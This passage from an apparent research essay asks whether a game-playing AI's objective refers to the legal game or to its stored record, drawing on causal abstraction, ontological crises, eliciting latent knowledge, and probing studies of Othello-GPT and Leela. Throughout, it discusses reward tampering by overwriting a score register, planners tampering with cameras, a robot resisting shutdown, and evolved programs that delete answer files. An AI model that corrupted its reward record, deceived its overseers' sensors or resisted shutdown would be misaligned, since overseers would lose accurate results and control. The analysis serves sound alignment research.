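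Testers can make this explanation less likely by judging the player on its actions rather than its statements, by setting tests where the correct act requires the player to give something up, and by using faults unlike any in training. The evidence would be stronger if the player, unprompted by any report, acted to prevent a fault that was about to give it a false win. Nobody would have asked it to classify anything, so it would have to use its own predictions. A player whose objective was to please the testers might still do the same if it predicted that they would see it.

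### Reading a model's beliefs as well as its behaviour

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an agent pursues from what it believes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn as text toward a goal square. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct each maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually put the goal close to its real position.

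They then compared the model's moves with the best moves in the real maze and in the reconstructed one. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstruction. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The altered-record test needs the same kind of evidence to show whether a player that accepts a false win has detected the fault.

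The method isn't reliable enough for that yet. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the reconstruction. Altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. So the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use in that form when it chooses a move.

In some mazes, Arghal and colleagues left a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A tic-tac-toe player based on a language model could have similar habits, which would make its behaviour harder to explain with a single objective.

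Their experiment also had no separating cases, because the text always matched the maze stored in the program. Researchers could create one by drawing the goal in the wrong place, telling the model where it really was, and seeing which square it went to. They would also need to know that the model understood the difference. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that gaps between an agent's world model and its environment limit what observers can infer about its goals from its behaviour. A player that knows nothing about memory cells has such a gap, which includes the whole difference between the game and its record.

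## Defining an objective over an abstraction with many physical encodings

Tests can show only which objective a player already has. Someone who builds a planner around an explicit objective can choose that objective, but must then write a formula for "X has won" that applies to a physical machine, which can encode a single board in an enormous number of ways.

### Scoring the decoded board

The simplest formula decodes the physical state p with the realization map R and scores the resulting board:

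U(p) = u(R(p))

The function u gives 1 for a board with three crosses in a line and 0 for any other board. In a machine with a million bits of memory, 18 of which hold the board, each board has 2^999,982 encodings, one for every pattern of the other bits. U gives all of them the same value. The operating system can move the board to another part of the chip without changing that value, as long as R follows the pointers.

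R is undefined when a cell contains the meaningless pair 11, so U needs a value for those states too. If the designers score an unreadable board as half a win, a player that is about to lose can gain by flipping one bit of an occupied cell.

The formula also gives 1 for the false win that one flipped bit produced. U assigns the same value to every encoding of a given board, but it applies the state criterion, so it is still an objective about the record.

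An objective about legal play has to score a history. Suppose e₁ to eₖ are the physical events that count as moves, in order, and M is a map that gives the move each event makes:

U(history) = u(replay(M(e₁), …, M(eₖ)))

Here "replay" applies the moves to an empty board according to the rules. The board cells don't appear in the formula, so overwriting them doesn't change U. For the false win, replaying the four real moves gives a board with no winner, so U is 0.

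The difficulty now lies in defining M. M can't identify a move by the bits the move leaves behind, because a forged cross leaves the same bits. If M instead identified a move by the signal that reaches the move routine, such as a number from 1 to 9, a capable player could send signals in O's name and choose terrible squares for O. To exclude this, M has to count a signal as O's move only if O's program chose it, so the history condition must refer to the causes of physical events as well as the events themselves. The definition must also specify whether O's program still chooses its moves after the player has tampered with it, which the rules of tic-tac-toe don't cover.

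### Which changes to the hardware are changes to the game

Causal abstraction is a theory that connects physical events with events in a simpler model, such as a game. It compares two causal models, each of which consists of variables and equations that determine their values. An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its equation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a high-level model faithfully describes the same thing as a low-level one. With R as the map between states, their main condition is:

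R(L(c, i)) = H(c′, ω(i))

L(c, i) is the state of the low-level model after intervention i under background conditions c. H is the high-level model, and c′ and ω(i) are the high-level counterparts of c and i. We should reach the same board whether we intervene on the hardware and decode the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the game. This extends the commuting condition from moves to other interventions.

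Beckers and Halpern also give a rule for finding a low-level intervention's high-level counterpart. We decode every low-level state compatible with the intervention. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the counterpart is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise there is no counterpart. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the high-level model contains each group's total of yes votes but no individual votes. Making one voter vote yes has no counterpart, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

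The table applies the rule to the bottom-right cell of the tic-tac-toe program. It treats the meaningless pair 11 as a fourth value of the square and includes the chip's temperature as a low-level variable.

| Intervention | What the bottom-right square could then be | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Set both bits to 01 | X | Put an X in the square |
| Set only the second bit to 1 | X or meaningless | None |
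| Set only the first bit to 0 | Empty or X | None |
| Set only the temperature | Anything | Do nothing |

The second row is the fault that produced the false win. It has no counterpart, even though the cell happened to end up as an X. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such cases as partial interventions on a high-level variable.

Heating the chip has no counterpart among the moves of the game, but the rule still translates it as doing nothing, because any board is compatible with any temperature. That is correct for mild heating. If the chip gets hot enough for cells to lose their charge, the board changes when doing nothing should have left it the same, and the condition fails. Beckers and Halpern have a similar example, in which the low-level variables are an object's mass, speed and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only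 the mass translates as doing nothing but changes both energies. They fix this by removing that intervention from the allowed ones.

We could also represent heating as a change to a cell's equation, from "keep your value" to "sometimes lose it". This is a *soft intervention*, and *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends the theory to include it. The counterpart in the game would then be a change to the rules of tic-tac-toe, which would produce a different but easily defined game where marks sometimes vanish.

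In the first row of the table, setting both bits to 01 has a valid high-level counterpart whether the move routine sets them or the player overwrites the cell, so the theory doesn't exclude forgery by itself. To separate the two cases, designers have to give the high-level model a variable for each move as well as each square, and allow interventions only on the moves. Playing the bottom right then means setting the player's output to 9 and letting the move routine do the rest. Writing to the cell directly intervenes on a square, which isn't allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as the ones "we care about for some reason or other". Designers can use the theory to check whether a given list of moves works consistently, but they have to supply the list themselves.

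### How many interventions must the abstraction cover?

If the list of allowed interventions is very short, almost anything counts as an abstraction. Beckers and Halpern take two unrelated models, fix the background conditions, and allow no intervention except doing nothing. Each model is then a high-level description of the other under the earliest definition, which Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. Putnam's rock is similar, since its states matched only a single run of a game. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also finds that when the allowed interventions are sparse, the definition permits maps that make no causal sense.

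A *strong* abstraction must have a low-level version of every possible high-level intervention. The strictest kind, a *constructive* abstraction, also assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. In the game program, each square has its own two bits, and the temperature belongs to a leftover group that the map ignores. Chalmers asked for nearly the same thing when he required each component of a formal state to have its own region. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from some technical conditions. If they are right, the requirement on interventions would already imply separate regions.

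Neural networks often spread quantities over overlapping sets of variables, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to cover this. In a small example, a model stores two bits as two real numbers by rotating the pair through 20 degrees, so (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34). Neither number alone stores either bit, but rotating the pair back recovers both. A network's internal record of a board might be mixed in this way across hundreds of numbers, and an objective over the abstraction could still treat it as the same board.

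Researchers can test such a claim more precisely on a network than on a brain or an economy, because they can measure and change every variable in the network. Even so, satisfying the definition may not be enough for an abstraction to predict correctly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case in which a low-level model correctly predicts the effects of interventions but an abstraction of it, in Beckers and Halpern's sense, does not. It proposes judging abstractions by whether they preserve correct predictions, instead of by intuitions about which models look like abstractions of others.

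### Acts with no counterpart in the game

These definitions suggest that a task-scoped objective is well defined exactly for the interventions on which the abstraction holds. Suppose the only allowed interventions are legal moves. As long as the abstraction holds for them, decoding the cells gives the same board as replaying the moves, so it doesn't matter which of the two boards "X has won" refers to. The objective has one value for each sequence of moves, however the machine stores the board.

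I think the proposal is right about these cases, but "exactly" is too strong. The flipped bit breaks the condition, yet someone who has adopted the history criterion can still say clearly that X hasn't won. The criterion extends the objective to cases where the abstraction fails, but it does so because the designers chose it, and they could have chosen to score the cells instead.

A planner that can foresee an act outside the abstraction needs some value for it. If the player could overheat the chip and destroy the board halfway through a game, the history criterion would give no result, because the game would never finish. Geiger and colleagues mention two conventions for low-level states that don't decode to any high-level state. One counts the consistency condition as false for those states, and the other maps them all to a special symbol. Either works for checking an abstraction, but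 neither assigns these states a value that the planner can use.

The value assigned to a destroyed game affects what the planner does. Suppose X has a 5% chance of winning from the current board. If a destroyed game is worth 0.5, the planner gains 0.45 on average by overheating the chip. If it is worth 0, the planner never gains by destroying a game, but it has a reason to protect the machine. For a planner that wins 80% of its games, a 1% chance of a breakdown lowers its expected wins by 0.008 per game. That might lead only to better cooling, although Cohen's argument about securing a reward shows how a small gain could keep justifying the use of more resources.

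Designers could also score a destroyed game at X's chance of winning from the last valid board. In the example, breaking the machine would then score 0.05, the same as playing on. This rule needs a reliable estimate of that chance. If a learned value function wrongly rates a lost position at 0.9, as in the example of the unusual pawns, the player could score 0.9 by destroying the machine before anyone discovers the mistake.

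Even where the abstraction holds throughout, the objective can favour getting a faster processor, as with Minsky's chess-playing machinery.

### When the player's model changes

So far the designers have supplied the map from hardware to game. A player that learns about its own machine may need to find one for itself, because its objective refers to things in its old model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the set of states in an agent's model its ontology. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces the ontology in which its goal was defined. Soares's diamond-making agent would face one if it replaced its atomic model with a quantum-mechanical one.

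De Blanc's solution has the same form as the formula for scoring a decoded board. If U is the utility function on old states, and φ maps new states to old ones, the new utility of a state s is U(φ(s)). The map can also give probabilities for several old states instead of picking one. A program chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible after translation. It does this by minimizing a standard measure of the difference between their probabilities, both for what happens after each action and for what the agent observes.

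He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one, then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten attempts at mapping the new corridor to the old one sends each end to the matching end and splits the middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The right end is still worth 1, and every other cell 0.

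The result is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, which was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor these are different cells. De Blanc's map gives 1 for the cell second from the right and about 0.5 for the one third from the left. The new information about the corridor separates two descriptions that the original goal did not choose between, and the structure of the two models determines which one the map favours.

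This method could tie a tic-tac-toe player's objective to the record of the game rather than the game itself. Suppose the player's old model contains only boards, and its new model also has memory cells that can suffer faults. The new model includes a state for a false win, which φ has to map to a board in the old model. The false win looks to the player like a real one and ends the game in the same way, so a map that matches predictions will probably send it to a won board. The player would then value the false win at 1.

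De Blanc also assumes that the agent's actions and sensors stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when they change. His method therefore doesn't cover a player that discovers it can write to memory. He calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. Demski and Garrabrant still listed ontological crises as an open problem in 2019, along with the related problem of moving between models of the same world at different levels of detail.

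A learned model may also merge states that an objective needs to keep apart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) proposes that an abstraction should preserve nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and make planning faster. These criteria support merging tic-tac-toe boards that are rotations or reflections of one another. But if no fault occurs during training, they also allow the learner to merge real and false wins, because the difference never affects which action is best.

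### What a variable in a model points to

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) asks how to connect an objective to the world when it refers to variables that an agent infers but never observes directly. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which are all inferred variables in their models of the world. They want the strangers to be happy, not just to believe that they are, so it isn't enough for an AI to maximize a person's estimate. An AI that learned by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds might learn to keep atrocities out of the news.

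Wentworth sees a conflict between two things we want to say about values: their inputs are the actual state of the world, but they also involve high-level objects that may not exist. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, but if ghosts don't exist, nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate that concern. The *pointers problem* is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in an agent's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

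He expects some variables to correspond to something in the world. Trees form a repeating pattern, so an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Legal positions in a game also form a pattern that another observer could discover, since they predict which moves the program will accept. But while the program works normally, the memory cells predict the same things. After a crash destroys both the cells and every log, "whose turn it is" may resemble the happiness of ghosts, because the player's model still has a value for it even though nobody is playing.

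A commenter who had written about the problem before replied that a general method for matching models might be the wrong aim. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person it works for doesn't, plans based on that belief could look terrible to the person even if the AI has their utility function exactly right. The commenter suggested giving the AI the person's starting beliefs as well as their values. The AI will still trust its own better model if those beliefs would lead the person to trust it. The commenter meant beliefs the person would endorse on reflection, including beliefs about what to do when something they value turns out not to exist.

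For the game, this means asking the designers what they would say about a false win once they understood memory faults. Most would presumably say that X hasn't won. Their answer seems a better reason for the history criterion than any match between models, and it is practical to get because a game's designers are usually available. But it doesn't help us find the variable in the player's network that it applies to.

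### Getting a model to report what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a training problem. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions will tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally, since it has to predict what the cameras show afterwards, but the predicted images don't reveal it. The problem is to train the model to report the information it has about events off camera. According to *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, the core difficulty is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

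Christiano and colleagues explain why the obvious way to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions, can fail. The method trains the reporter on cases where people know the answers. One reporter might faithfully translate the model's internal state, while another might predict what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that as its answer. If people's answers in training are all correct, both reporters get every training question right. They disagree only when the cameras mislead people.

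In tic-tac-toe, the reporter has to answer whether X won by legal moves. Designers are in a much better position here than in the general problem, because simulated faults and a separate log give them correct answers to train on. Training on those answers would penalize a reporter that only reads the cells, but not one that predicts what the log records.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), researchers trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained simple probes on the models' internal activity. The probes could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one, which is encouraging for the idea of detecting a false win from a player's network. But the researchers created the mistakes themselves and knew the correct answers, so the experiment was easier than the case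 that worries Christiano and colleagues. The research group EleutherAI writes on its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project page that there is still no surefire way to understand what trained models believe.

If such a method worked, a planner could use the reported variable as its objective. That objective would depend on the player's beliefs, as Hibbard's proposal does, and the reporter would also need protection from changes.

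### Objectives about computations

Another approach defines the objective over computations instead of physical states. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) describes an agent whose loss, a number it tries to make small, depends on what programs output, which is a mathematical fact, and on which facts about those outputs are physically manifest. "Physically manifest" here refers roughly to which programs the universe runs. Any physical process that runs the same program counts the same way, so the loss function needs no list of encodings.

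Kosoy and Appel start from a criticism of agents like AIXI. The laws of physics contain no terms for a camera or a motor, so such an agent has to add *bridge rules* that locate its observations and actions in the physical world. A realization map is a bridge rule for a game. Kosoy and Appel want to replace these rules with a general procedure.

In their framework, each hypothesis about the world includes a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs. The set can differ between hypotheses, so the loss stays defined when atoms are replaced with quantum fields. An operation called the *bridge transform* determines which facts about programs are manifest. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have required a different physical state.

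This test requires the agent to have *Knightian* uncertainty, which means it holds a set of probability distributions without choosing between them. It judges a plan by the highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't consider what the world would be like if the answer were 5, so the test would always find that the universe is running "2 + 2". Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform counts more or less every program as always running, which is the sceptic's conclusion about rocks.

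For tic-tac-toe, let G be a program that contains the rules, the player's program and O's program, and outputs the winner. The loss could be 0 if the universe runs G and G outputs "X", and 1 otherwise. G's output depends only on the rules and programs it contains, so writing a 1 to the score register does not change it. The player can affect the output through its choices, because its own program is part of G.

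The framework has a serious difficulty, which Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*. Making more facts manifest can never increase the loss. In her example, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither must be worst or tied for worst, and having both must be best or tied for best. It follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that creating another separate world can never make things worse. But most people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the framework could then describe human values, Kosoy said she didn't know and listed some possibilities. In a later review, she still called this the strongest objection. She reported little progress on the open problems, but no new problems.

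The principle does less harm to a game objective. It means that running a game that X loses can't be worse than running no game, so a player can't gain by destroying the machine to escape defeat, which seems acceptable. But if the loss is 0 whenever the universe runs some game that X wins, a player that is about to lose could satisfy its objective by starting a second game against a very weak opponent. Designers can avoid this by specifying both programs in G, but not if O is a person, because nobody has a program for that person. They might then have to let G read O's moves from the physical world, which again requires a map from physical events to moves.

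Kosoy and Appel's mathematics covers only finite sets of states, and they hadn't yet proved that agents of this kind learn better than ordinary ones. I treat their work as a precise statement of what an objective about computations could be, not as a design someone could build.

### One altered register

The proposals differ when X has lost, the score register contains 0, and the player can change it to 1 before the training update reads it. In the table, "win" means that the objective assigns the altered machine the same value as a real win.

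| What the objective scores | Is the altered register a win? | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The decoded game state | No if R works out the winner from the cells; yes if R reads it from the register | R |
| The replayed moves | No | M, including which causes make an event a move |
| The winner variable in a causal abstraction that allows interventions on every variable | Yes | The high-level model |
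| The same variable, with interventions allowed only on moves | No value | A value for acts outside the abstraction |
| A variable in the player's own model | Depends on whether the variable follows the moves or the register | A way to identify the variable |
| The output of the program G | No | G, including a program for O |

The third row is correct even though causal abstraction was supposed to keep the game separate from the hardware. If the high-level model has a variable for the winner, and the register stores it, then writing a 1 to the register corresponds to setting the winner to X in the model. A strong abstraction requires such a high-level intervention to exist. The intervention correctly describes what follows in the program, including the reward, and an objective defined on that variable does not distinguish a winner set this way from one that the referee worked out from the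 board.

For a game with known rules, scoring the replayed moves seems the most practical choice. It gives a definite answer for the register, and designers can write M for a particular machine and test it against simulated faults. They would still have to build a planner that uses this formula, and the planner would need accurate beliefs about which events have happened. Using the formula's result as a training reward instead would bring back the problem of the record r′.

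## Systems that have no model of their hardware

An objective defined over replayed moves determines whether altering a register counts as a win, but this matters only for a player that can consider altering one. The networks inside chess and Go programs take a board as input and output numbers about moves. If nothing in such a network represents a register, the difference between a real win and one that is only recorded might not affect how the program plays.

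### Why the difference might have no effect

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An objective can favour one outcome over another only if the system represents some difference between them.
2. A chess network represents positions, moves and results, but not the hardware that stores them.
3. So its objective can't favour a real win over a false record of one, or the reverse, and nothing the network does depends on which of the two the objective is about.

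The simple tic-tac-toe learner fits this description, because it looks up the same table entry for a false win as for a real one. It would choose the same squares whether we labelled the entries "chance of winning" or "chance of a 1 in the register".

The first premise is doubtful as a claim about meaning. On Millikan's theory, for example, a player's internal state could represent a legal win even if the player accepts every false win. The argument needs only a narrower claim about choice, which seems right, that a system can't choose an act because of a difference that appears nowhere in its calculations. Being able to perform the act isn't enough either. A Go program could arrange its stones to spell out a threat, but it couldn't learn from its training games or its search that an opponent might read the message and resign.

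The conclusion goes further than the premises, which support a claim about what the objective favours but not about everything the network does. Hardware can affect what a network does even if the network doesn't represent the hardware. For instance, an overheated processor may change the network's moves.

### The chess robot that resists being switched off

Stephen Omohundro opened his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, which he argued would, without special precautions, resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from Jan Broersen's research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, rejects this reasoning.

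According to the post, people define the space a chess program searches, and the program's goal has meaning only within that space. More computing power lets the program search more of that space. A plan to get resources from the outside world isn't in the space, so "by definition" the program can't adopt it. The post accepts that a program with a wider search space could be dangerous. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, it would not be surprising if the drone killed its opponent.

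This describes AlphaZero's search well, since its tree contains only positions that legal moves can reach. It is less convincing about Omohundro's example, because a robot also has to move the pieces. Suppose the robot plans its arm movements with a model of the room and scores each plan by whether it goes on to win. If the model predicts that a hand reaching for the switch will end the game, the robot's search space includes blocking the hand, even though nobody added that as a chess strategy. If the arm only runs a fixed routine for each move, the search space includes no such plan and the post's argument holds.

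Whether a chess system's objective is confined to the game therefore depends on which events the running system can predict and use to compare plans, not on the definition of chess. For a trained network, that is partly an empirical question.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for an internal representation of the Othello board in a network trained only on lists of moves. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the type used in language models, to predict a legal next move from earlier moves such as "A4". They gave it no rules and no information about how the squares fit together.

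After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was also low, at 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe, which was nonlinear, got 98.3% of squares right, compared with about 74% for probes trained on an untrained network. Linear probes, which just add up weighted activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time.

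Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, which the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect. In their tests, a linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 75% accuracy, while one for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6%.

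A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, so both teams edited the internal board to see whether the predictions changed to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity step by step until their probe reported a different colour on one square. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activity. Both then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error.

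| Edit to the internal board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change to a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change to a board that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row resembles the flipped bit in the tic-tac-toe program. The list of moves still determined the real position, but the network's predictions followed an altered board that no legal game could produce.

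To get these results, Li and colleagues had to edit several of the network's layers in turn. In one example, they changed a disc's colour in one layer and the next layer changed it back, apparently because later layers also use the list of moves. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict legal moves, not to win. A system can therefore correct its own record without an objective that favours doing so, even when it looks like a player repairing a faulty cell because it cares about the real game.

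The internal board only partly explains the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The network may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, although editing the internal board still changed its predictions late in the game.

Later studies found similar boards in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples.

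### Future moves in a chess network

Othello-GPT can represent a position without looking any further ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a network that chooses strong moves. It comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero, and they ran it without the engine's usual search. The network takes the current board and returns a probability for each legal move. It keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to tell what that activity represents.

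The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook move before the knight has moved.

The first test replaced the activity on a single square with activity from a slightly different board. Doing this to the square where the third move would land, such as h4, had an unusually large effect, enough on average to reduce the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the boards, even the most sensitive of the other squares had a much smaller effect.

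They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It uses a table of numbers to control how much information passes between each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this table to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the whole network, cut the correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less.

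A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same type of probe had an accuracy of 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles with a single best line, so their results don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. They also didn't test whether it compares alternative lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network does consider several lines and can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies a lot with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned preferences can override look-ahead, so a network may not play a good continuation even when it represents one.

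Of these networks, Leela's is the most likely to have a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it seems to do some search internally. Everything researchers have identified in that search concerns pieces, squares and moves.

### Does the absence of hardware follow?

None of these researchers tested for a representation of memory cells or a score register. A failed search would be only weak evidence that no such representation exists, because the first linear probes of Othello-GPT missed the model's representation of the board.

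There is a better argument from the inputs. Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's receives nothing from the score register, so its activity can't keep track of the register except through changes in the board. (This assumes that the machine runs the network correctly.)

The network could still contain general information about computers, as a language model does, even if it cannot observe the machine it runs on. But there is no obvious reason why training on chess positions would produce that information. The second premise therefore looks very plausible for networks of this kind.

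Othello-GPT also gives a reason for caution. The network was not given a representation of the board, but it learned one during training because this helped it predict legal moves. Training could likewise produce a partial representation of the hardware if the hardware's state affected the training results in a regular way and the inputs contained some sign of that state.

### What a general agent has to model

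In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. They model the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, at least two actions and no reward. The agent sees the full state, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.

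A goal in their theorem is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who can see only the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ such that:

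|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a goal might be to repeat an action many times and have it succeed either at most 40 times or more than 40 times. The agent's first move shows which option it is pursuing, and a competent agent will usually pursue the more likely one. Varying the threshold of 40 then narrows down the action's probability of success.

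If the true probability is 0.5, the depth is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer goals give a tighter limit. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. With the same depth and δ, the limit for an event with a probability of one in a million is about 0.00015, which is 149 times the probability. So an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having a useful estimate of how often a memory fault occurs.

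Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

"Environment" covers only the states in the chosen decision process. If the states are chess positions, the theorem can show that an agent contains a model of chess, including how its opponent tends to reply, but not that it models the computer. If the states include files and a score register, an agent that can carry out long sequences of instructions about them must contain a model of how its actions change them, but it may still have no model of the electrical charges that store them.

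A player trained only to win doesn't clearly meet the conditions even for chess. Its training doesn't require it to reach arbitrary sequences of positions on request, and a captured piece can't return unless the process continues into a new game. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain enough information to recover a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

Real agents rarely see their whole environment, and most of a computer's memory is hidden from the programs running on it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with incomplete information and to agents that choose partly at random.

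### Exploits that nothing modelled

Several experiments in artificial evolution cast doubt on the idea that a system without a model of its hardware will stay within its task. In these experiments, a program makes random changes to many candidate designs, tests them, and keeps the ones that score well.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit on a chip that software could rewire. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock, although each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the input changes. Thompson's program loaded each design, a string of 1,800 bits, onto the real chip, played it ten short tones, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies.

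The circuit worked after about 4,100 generations of 50 designs each. When Thompson analysed it, he found that it needed only 32 cells, and that some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. Holding one such cell's output constant still badly disrupted the circuit. He suggested that the cells might interact through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of cases from researchers in the field, adds that the circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that chip.

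A designer normally treats the cells as logic gates that switch between 0 and 1, and avoids arrangements in which the usual map from voltages to bits no longer predicts what the circuit will do. Thompson's program measured voltages, so it did not exclude those arrangements.

The evolved radio, a circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers, is a similar case. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reports that Bird and Layzell had wanted an oscillator, which produces a repeating signal of its own. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), they found after much testing that a long track on the circuit board was acting as the antenna. Their paper, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, presents the result as a case of a new sensor evolving. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says that they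 also found it hard to explain the workings of many of their other circuits, including those that broke no rules.

Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 competition in which students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used an evolved neural network that received the board and returned the coordinates of its move. Its coordinate encoding allowed extremely large numbers, so it could choose a square very far from the rest of the game. Many opponents expanded their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the match. At one byte per square, a board a million squares wide and a million high would need about a terabyte.

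Nothing in this account suggests that the network represented its opponents' memory. Some variants happened to choose distant squares, the competition software recorded wins for them, and selection kept those variants. The moves were legal because the board had no edge. The results count as victories only if a player can win by forfeit as well as by getting five in a row.

In another case, researchers were evolving programs whose output had to match answers recorded in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all the other programs. The researchers inspected the programs and found them still plainly broken.

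### An exploit without an objective

These cases show that a system's behavior can depend on hardware it doesn't represent. The narrower claim about objectives could still hold, because selection can produce a system that exploits its hardware even if nothing in the system aims at the hardware.

Because selection works on recorded results, it can favour a variant that produces a false record. Finding such a variant takes luck and many attempts, but no foresight. Thompson tested roughly 200,000 designs before the circuit worked reliably.

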